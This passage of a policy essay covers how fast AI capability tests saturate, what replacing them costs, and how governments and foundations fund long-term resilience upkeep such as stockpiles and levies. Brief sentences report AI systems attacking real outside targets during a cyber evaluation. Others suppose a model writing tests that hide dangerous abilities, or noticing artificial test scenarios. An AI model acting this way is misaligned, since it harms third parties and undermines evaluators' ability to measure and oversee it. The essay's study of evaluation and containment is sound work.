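| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle games) | Below 1%, March 2026 | 99.9%, September 2026 | About 5 months |
| Zero Energy | Two models succeeded in every completed run when first tested | Same | None |

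These are only four observations, and two have nothing to do with dangerous abilities. The sample is also biased towards short-lived tests, because a test attracts attention when a model beats it. FrontierMath Erdős, a newer test made of unsolved mathematics problems, may last longer. A year is a reasonable planning figure for the life of a test of the strongest models, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A one-year life implies an annual replacement rate of about 100%, compared with 25% for the anthrax vaccine in the US stockpile.

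Making a test harder extends its life less than one might hope. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If D is the doubling time and a test's hardest tasks are k times as long as those models can manage today, the test lasts

D × log₂(k)

A test with tasks eight times as long as models can now manage therefore stays useful for about 14 months, and one with tasks 64 times as long for about 28. If today's models could manage one-hour tasks, a test would need tasks that take an expert about 27,000 working years to stay useful for ten years. AISI does not present the trend as a forecast, and in November 2025 it estimated a slower doubling time of eight months. At that rate, the ten-year test would need tasks of about 18 working years, which is still impractical. Progress with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5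 was then faster than either trend.

A test that the best models have beaten still has some use. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used a cyber range called The Last Ones to assess models that anyone can download. The best of them, GLM-5.2, got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI estimated that such models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. An old range can therefore help to show how long defenders have before an ability becomes freely available.

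A saturated test may also have served its purpose. AISI said the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber ability, the highest level in the company's framework. Once a model reaches the top level, harder tests of the same ability matter less than tests of whether its safeguards work and how it performs against active defenders.

### What renewal costs

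Writers of Tier 4 problems could earn $7,500 for each one that OpenAI's o4-mini model failed to solve, so the rewards for 50 problems came to at most $375,000. Replacing the set every 14 months forever at that price would have a present cost of $10.9 million at a 3% discount rate, about 29 times the price of the first set. This excludes the cost of Epoch AI's staff and the audit, but even a total several times larger would be small compared with the cost of a medical stockpile.

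A simulated network probably costs more. If ten specialists worked on Zero Energy for five months at £150,000 a year each, including overheads, it cost £625,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on it cost only about $2,000. The British government announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. At the same assumed rate, they would cost at least £15 million a year, and building two such networks a year would take about 8% of that.

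Some test organisers replace their questions so often that leakage hardly matters. First Proof (2026) gives AI systems ten new research problems in each round and publishes everything afterwards. In October 2026, thirty experts spent two days each grading 50 answers from five systems. At an assumed $1,000 per expert per day, grading all the answers cost $60,000, while GPT-6 Astra's attempt at the ten problems cost $36. But new questions do not prevent saturation. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, the best system solved nine, and every problem was solved by at least one system.

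### What outlasts any one test

AISI has replaced its testing methods several times since 2023, moving from questions in a chat window to short hacking exercises and then to exercises on whole networks. The people who learned from each set of tests could build the next. They are probably the institute's most durable asset as long as they stay, but AI companies want the same specialists and can usually pay more. Losing the team would be worse than losing a test network, because a new team would have to relearn how to build one.

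Evaluators also need secure access to models before release, with safeguards off. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before its public launch. One round of access per model is not enough, because a later version can be more capable than the one tested. In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed a second range, Cooling Tower. A newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

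Testers may need legal powers to keep their access to a model when a company would rather not give it. AISI began without the power to demand access, so it relied on companies agreeing. Its December results cover only OpenAI's models, although it expects to test other companies' models. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require access to a general-purpose model for evaluation and fine a company that refuses. Such a power remains after a test saturates, but it is of little use without staff who can run a good test.

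Software for running tests can also stay in use while the questions are replaced many times. For its study of unauthorised attacks, AISI used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the surrounding computers. AISI chose a full simulation because AI systems told only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation had recently attacked real outside targets. As models improve, test laboratories therefore need stronger containment as well as harder questions.

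### Tests written by AI

Petri's simulations already replace some of the work engineers would otherwise do to build real networks. AI also helped audit FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of these errors were real. After mathematicians checked the problems, the final share was 42%. AI made the search faster, but Epoch AI still relied on people to decide what was wrong.

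Grading is easier to automate when a computer can check the answer. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe 68 mathematics problems that were unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks every step, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other systems solved none. Nobody has to write an answer key, and none existed to leak when the test began. A cyber range can offer a similar check, such as whether the attacker obtained the administrator's password data. Judging whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen is harder, because the conclusive experiment would be dangerous.

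If AI did half of the work on a range like Zero Energy, the assumed cost would fall from £625,000 to about £310,000. Building the range faster would help more, because the models improved so much during the five months of construction. But an AI system may build a network that is secure only against attacks it knows about. A stronger model could then find an easy way in that the AI and its human reviewers had missed, as happened with the router in Zero Energy, and the test would overstate the stronger model's ability.

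When the models that write and take a test come from the same family, they may share blind spots, so the test would omit tasks that neither can do. The model being tested might also recognise the scenario as artificial because its style is familiar. A model could even write tests that miss a dangerous ability so that its successors pass, though there is no evidence that one has done this. Evaluators can reduce these risks by using models from several companies and having people write some of the tasks, which would also keep those people in practice.

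They can also try a new AI-written test on older models whose relative abilities they already know. If the models that did worst on The Last Ones score above those that did best, the new test is flawed. This check is cheap and would catch many bad tests, but it works only for abilities that older models have, so it can't show whether the test will correctly measure a model stronger than all of them.

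## Who pays for upkeep year after year

Teams that write new tests for AI models and laboratories that check sewage for viruses need funding every year. In the United States, funding for sewage testing was in doubt by 2026, only a few years after COVID-19. Elected governments pay for most upkeep of this kind, so what voters reward may partly explain why its funding is insecure.

### What voters reward

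Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether Americans reward presidents for preparing for disasters. They combined results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in the country's 3,141 counties. For each county, they added up spending in the three years before an election, separating relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and fire training. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so a county that always votes Republican could not distort the result.

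Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person added about 0.8 percentage points to the vote share of the president's party, and roughly $27,000 of relief bought one extra vote. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

This could be short-sightedness, or voters may care less about when the government spends than about whether they receive the money themselves. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals. Money for clearing debris, which helps a whole town, won none, and nearly all preparedness spending also pays for things that people share. Upkeep does badly under either explanation, because it is a shared good and voters are less likely to notice a clean drain than a new levee that a mayor opens with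 a ceremony.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated the return on preparedness spending. Counties that had received 1% more of it over the previous two presidential terms had about 0.1% less damage in the current term, or $7 of damage avoided for every dollar spent. To include later savings, they assumed that preparations lose 6% of their effect each year, a rate borrowed from research on factory equipment, which raised the estimate to $15. Their formula gives about $28 if preparations lose 2% a year and $5 if they lose 20%. At 6%, the estimate's statistical uncertainty ranges from about $3 to $27. New projects would probably return less than past ones, because governments tend to start with the most urgent.

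Later research gives a more favourable picture of voters. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between preparedness and relief. Patient people chose more preparedness, but people who had lived through a disaster or expected one did not consistently do so. Bechtel and Mannino then varied what they told people about a dam that would prevent about $20 million of flood damage. Some were told it would cost $2 million, others $8 million or $14 million. Information about cost and effectiveness changed support in the expected direction, and to a similar degree whatever party people favoured.

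If voters undervalue preparedness partly because they misjudge its price and benefits, governments could win some support by publishing the figures. But people can support a dam in a survey without giving anything up, whereas in an election they weigh it against schools and tax cuts.

Voters who reward disaster relief may be acting rationally. *Learning about voter rationality* (2023) argues that events outside politicians' control can change how sensible people vote, because those events reveal something about the people in office. Voters can see during a flood whether the government can organise buses and shelters, but in a dry year they can't tell whether a levee would hold unless somebody tests it and publishes the result.

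Project Impact, a US programme of the late 1990s, tried to make preparedness visible. It gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in counties with a funded community than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra warn that other differences between the counties could explain this. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was later credited with limiting the damage.

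### How long people remember a disaster

In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% put hurricane protection first. The two polls asked different questions, which exaggerates the fall but is unlikely to explain all of it. Preparations had also slipped after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The federal government began a larger levee system that it expected to finish in 1978, then moved the date to 1991 and later to 2008, three years after Katrina hit.

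Flood insurance gives a better measure, because people have to renew it with their own money every year. The economist Justin Gallagher reported in 2014 that the number of US households with flood insurance jumps in the year after a flood, then falls steadily back to normal over about nine years. People in unflooded places with the same local television also bought more insurance, but the increase was about a third as large as in flooded places.

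People seem to remember floods for longer when they decide where to live. In 2019 Václav Fanta and colleagues published a study of 1,293 settlements founded over nine centuries in the Czech lands, a period with seven extreme floods. For about a generation after each flood, people founded new villages in safer places, but the next generation built closer to the river again.

These intervals are a poor match for how long emergency goods last. If a government buys masks with a five-year shelf life in the year after an epidemic, they need replacing when interest is already fading. A respirator that lasts ten years needs replacing when interest has gone. The second purchase is therefore most at risk. Some countries have tried to take the decision to replace supplies out of the yearly budget.

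### Finland's levy on energy

Finland pays for its emergency stockpile through a small charge on fuel and electricity. Under a 1992 law on security of supply, the National Emergency Supply Agency manages the money in a fund outside the state budget. Parliament therefore does not have to vote on funding for the stockpile each year, and a finance minister looking for savings has little to gain from cutting it.

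For many years the levy was 0.68 cents on a litre of petrol and 0.013 cents on a kilowatt-hour of electricity. A driver who bought 1,000 litres a year paid €6.80, and a household that used 5,000 kilowatt-hours paid 65 cents. The levy has raised roughly €40 million to €50 million a year, or about €8 per person.

In 2018 the government set a target of holding enough imported fuel for five months of normal use and enough grain for six. Companies store much of this under contract and rotate it through ordinary trade, selling old grain to mills and replacing it with the new harvest. Other laws require fuel importers and drug companies to hold their own stocks. Drug companies must hold three to ten months of normal sales, depending on the medicine.

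Finland opened its stores of protective equipment in March 2020, when most of Europe was short of masks. Unlike many of its neighbours, it had some in stock, but they were old, and hospitals soon needed far more. The country's emergency supply agency hurriedly committed about €10 million to buying masks from China through two private intermediaries. Masks that arrived in April were unfit for hospital use, and the agency's chief executive resigned within days.

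The levy had worked as designed. The fund had money, and the fuel and grain were in good order. Despite this secure funding, nobody had arranged to rotate masks through hospitals, as grain is rotated through mills, and the agency had little practice buying medical goods in a crisis.

The levy can also lose value. A charge fixed in cents is worth a third less after 20 years of 2% inflation. Electric cars reduce revenue further because, at the rates above, a petrol car that uses 7 litres per 100 kilometres brings in about 20 times as much as an electric car that uses 18 kilowatt-hours over the same distance.

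### Switzerland's compulsory stocks

The Swiss government owns few of the goods in its national reserve. Under the National Economic Supply Act, companies that import or first sell certain essential goods must sign a contract to keep a minimum stock. The stocks must cover about four and a half months' normal use of petrol, diesel and heating oil, three months of jet fuel, and three to four months of most listed foods, such as sugar, rice and cooking oil. The requirement also applies to some medicines, including antibiotics.

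The companies own the goods and rotate them through their ordinary business without instruction from the state. The government guarantees the bank loans that pay for the stocks, so companies can borrow cheaply. Industry bodies collect a charge on imports and use it to reimburse the companies for storage and interest. Shoppers and drivers ultimately pay roughly 12 to 15 francs per person a year. The US Strategic National Stockpile had a budget of about $2.50 per person in 2022, though it holds no food or fuel.

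Switzerland uses its reserves fairly often, which keeps the system in practice. In 2018, the Rhine ran so low that barges could not carry full loads, and the government let companies draw on their fuel stocks. It has also released antibiotics when manufacturers could not deliver. Each release tests whether the stocks exist and can reach customers.

The weak point of compulsory stocks is that they cover only listed goods. Until 2018, a state-owned alcohol business in Switzerland held a reserve of ethanol. The government then sold the business, and the reserve lapsed because no law required the new owner to keep it. In spring 2020, the country struggled to find enough ethanol for hand disinfectant. The government has since restored the reserve as a compulsory stock.

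Taking something off the list is harder. In 2019 the government proposed to stop storing coffee, which has almost no calories and so does little to keep people alive. Coffee drinkers objected, as did most of the companies that the scheme reimbursed for holding the stocks, and coffee stayed on the list. An arrangement whose beneficiaries defend it is likely to survive long periods without a crisis, but it will also keep protecting some things that no longer matter.

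### Endowments, contracts and inspections

An endowment can pay for upkeep without a levy or a yearly vote. If its investments earn 3% after inflation, maintaining an asset that loses 20% a year takes an endowment of 6.7 times the purchase price, while an asset that loses 2% a year needs only two thirds of the price. Endowments are therefore much more practical for things that wear out slowly, such as bridges, than for things that expire quickly, such as masks.

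The City Bridge Foundation, an endowment that traces its origins to 1282, uses income from property and investments to maintain London Bridge, Tower Bridge and three other bridges over the Thames. In Pittsburgh, bridge maintenance had to compete with the police and parks for money every year. This comparison makes endowments look better than they are, because we rarely hear about the medieval bridge funds that went bankrupt or were stolen.

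Contracts are easier to arrange, but they end on a known date and can fail sooner. They did so at the US vaccine centres of 2012, where payments for readiness were optional. A long contract protects upkeep only if it makes those payments compulsory.

A legal duty to inspect costs the legislature little and can last a long time. In 1967 a bridge between Ohio and West Virginia collapsed and killed 46 people. Congress responded with national standards for regular bridge inspections, which inspectors still carry out, although few Americans now remember the disaster. But required inspections don't ensure repairs, and the Fern Hollow bridge was inspected for decades without being repaired.

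| Arrangement | How the money or duty comes to an end | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | Legislators leave it out | Upkeep stops between disasters |
| Levy paid into a separate fund | Legislators change the law | The fund buys the wrong goods; inflation shrinks the levy |
| Duty on companies to hold stock | Legislators or ministers change the rules | The list omits something important |
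| Endowment | Investments fail or trustees divert the money | The purpose becomes outdated |
| Multi-year contract | It expires | Payments for readiness turn out to be optional |
| Duty to inspect | Legislators change the law | Owners ignore the findings |

A levy or a legal duty continues until somebody acts to end it, usually in public, whereas a yearly budget line lapses if enough people forget about it. This is a strong reason to prefer a levy or a duty for a danger with no end date, as long as somebody regularly reviews what it pays for.

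The review matters more for AI than for grain. A law that required companies to run a particular test of hacking ability every year could remain in force for decades after every model could pass it. A better law would let an agency choose the test, and would require either a test that the strongest current models do not all pass or evidence that safeguards work against those models.

### Who pays for resilience against AI

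The largest private source of money for AI resilience is probably the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. On March 24, 2026, it promised at least $1 billion in grants over the following year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, by the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, divides the money among disease research, jobs, community programmes and AI resilience. The pledge is part of a longer-term commitment of $25 billion to resilience and disease research, but the foundation has not published how that sum is split between the two.

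Taylor's plan for resilience covered biological threats, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who runs the programme, later added cybersecurity, with a focus on organisations that cannot afford to defend themselves. He wrote in an essay that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million of resilience grants and would soon publish them. At the start of October, his essay was still the latest resilience news on the foundation's homepage.

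By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion of commitments across all programmes in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report. The $130 million for resilience would be 13% of those commitments, though the final share could be higher.

Zaremba calls resilience "a permanent discipline", but neither he nor Taylor explains whether the grants will pay for running costs, or for how long. The foundation's other grants suggest that it has no single policy:

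- OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, about $307,000 each on average. The grants are unrestricted, so a recipient can spend the money on salaries or rent.
- Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, describe more than $125 million of grants to preserve scientific datasets as well as create them. Preserving data is a form of upkeep.
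- OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) sets out a $60 million programme to reach 100 million farmers over three years. Farmers will still need forecasts in the fourth year.

In September 2026 OpenAI, separately from the foundation, promised $1 billion of subsidised access to its cybersecurity models, training and technical support for organisations that run essential services, under *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Staff will keep some of what they learn, and the flaws they repair will stay repaired. But when the subsidy ends, a water company that relies on a subsidised model will have to pay full price or switch to another model.

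The foundation could afford to pay for upkeep permanently. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). At a 3% return, $4 billion would endow the whole US wastewater monitoring network. Buying reusable respirators for all 50 million essential workers and replacing them forever would cost about $15.8 billion. Together, the two would use 12% of the foundation's assets, but also most of the $25 billion, leaving little for disease research.

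Nearly all of this wealth is in shares of one company, OpenAI. The foundation began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand and gave away $41 million that year. To fund an endowment it would have to sell many shares, and it might prefer to wait while the price is rising. One advantage of holding them is that the foundation grows richer as AI becomes more capable and perhaps more dangerous. But a serious accident involving an OpenAI model could destroy much of the shares' value just as society needed the money. Shares in other industries, or government bonds, would be a safer way to pay for upkeep.

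The International AI Safety Report found that the evidence for most resilience measures is thin, so it is also unclear which ones a funder should pay for. A permanent endowment for an untested measure could keep paying for it long after better options appear. A funder could reasonably start with grants that last a few years and include money for evaluation, then endow the measures that prove useful. Someone would have to decide which measures to endow before the first grants run out.

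### Planning for a short danger or a long one

Funders disagree about how to handle this uncertainty. Some favour equipment that will still work after governments lose interest, as the Federation of American Scientists does with its respirator caches. This view is persuasive for airborne diseases, because the physics of filtering particles will not change, but much less so for cybersecurity, where equipment that nobody updates soon becomes a security risk.

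Others would rather pay for people and institutions that can change their methods as the threat changes, which is what Bernardi and colleagues mean by resilience. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a similar case on economic grounds. Jackson, of the US policy research organisation RAND, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He therefore argues that countries should compare the benefits they get from AI after subtracting the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption, and that a country that copes well with these problems could overtake one that first built the most advanced systems.

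To illustrate the argument with made-up numbers, suppose that AI adds 4% a year to the output of two countries, but accidents reduce annual growth by 1 percentage point in the better-prepared country and 1.5 in the other. After 20 years, the better-prepared country is 10% ahead. Even if its rival starts with a 5% lead from building the technology first, the better-prepared country catches up in about ten years. The advantage disappears if resilience itself lowers annual growth by more than half a percentage point.

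Jackson's four scenarios are explorations of what could happen, not measurements of real costs, so they cannot show whether the advantage is that large. The argument may still be politically useful, because governments readily spend money to keep up with their rivals, whereas Healy and Malhotra found that voters do not reward spending on preparedness. The argument is weakest for the worst dangers, because a country that recovers well from frequent accidents can still be unable to recover from a single catastrophe.

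William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress within a few years, and that some preparations cannot wait until that begins. If most of the danger falls in those years, a funder has reason to spend heavily now, because money saved for upkeep in 2050 will arrive too late.

The upkeep formulas show how much the duration of a danger matters. The table compares a danger that lasts three years on average with one that never ends, using a 3% discount rate.

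| | Danger lasts three years on average | Danger never ends |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from a single purchase that loses 20% a year, as a share of what full upkeep gives | 64% | 13% |
| The same for an asset that loses 2% a year | 95% | 60% |
| Protection lost by buying a year late | 30% | 3% |

If the danger is short, upkeep matters fairly little and delay matters a great deal. If it is permanent, a year's delay hardly matters, but buying without upkeep loses most of the possible protection. Skipping upkeep is easier to correct than buying late, because someone who buys early can decide later whether to pay for upkeep, while nobody can buy protection for a year that has already passed.

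That favours buying soon, even for people who expect the danger to last. But leaving the upkeep money until later would be unwise if public concern fades within ten years. A government or foundation could set the money aside at purchase and let trustees release it if the danger passes. The City Bridge Foundation works in a similar way. Since the 1990s it has been able to give charities in London any money it does not need for its bridges.
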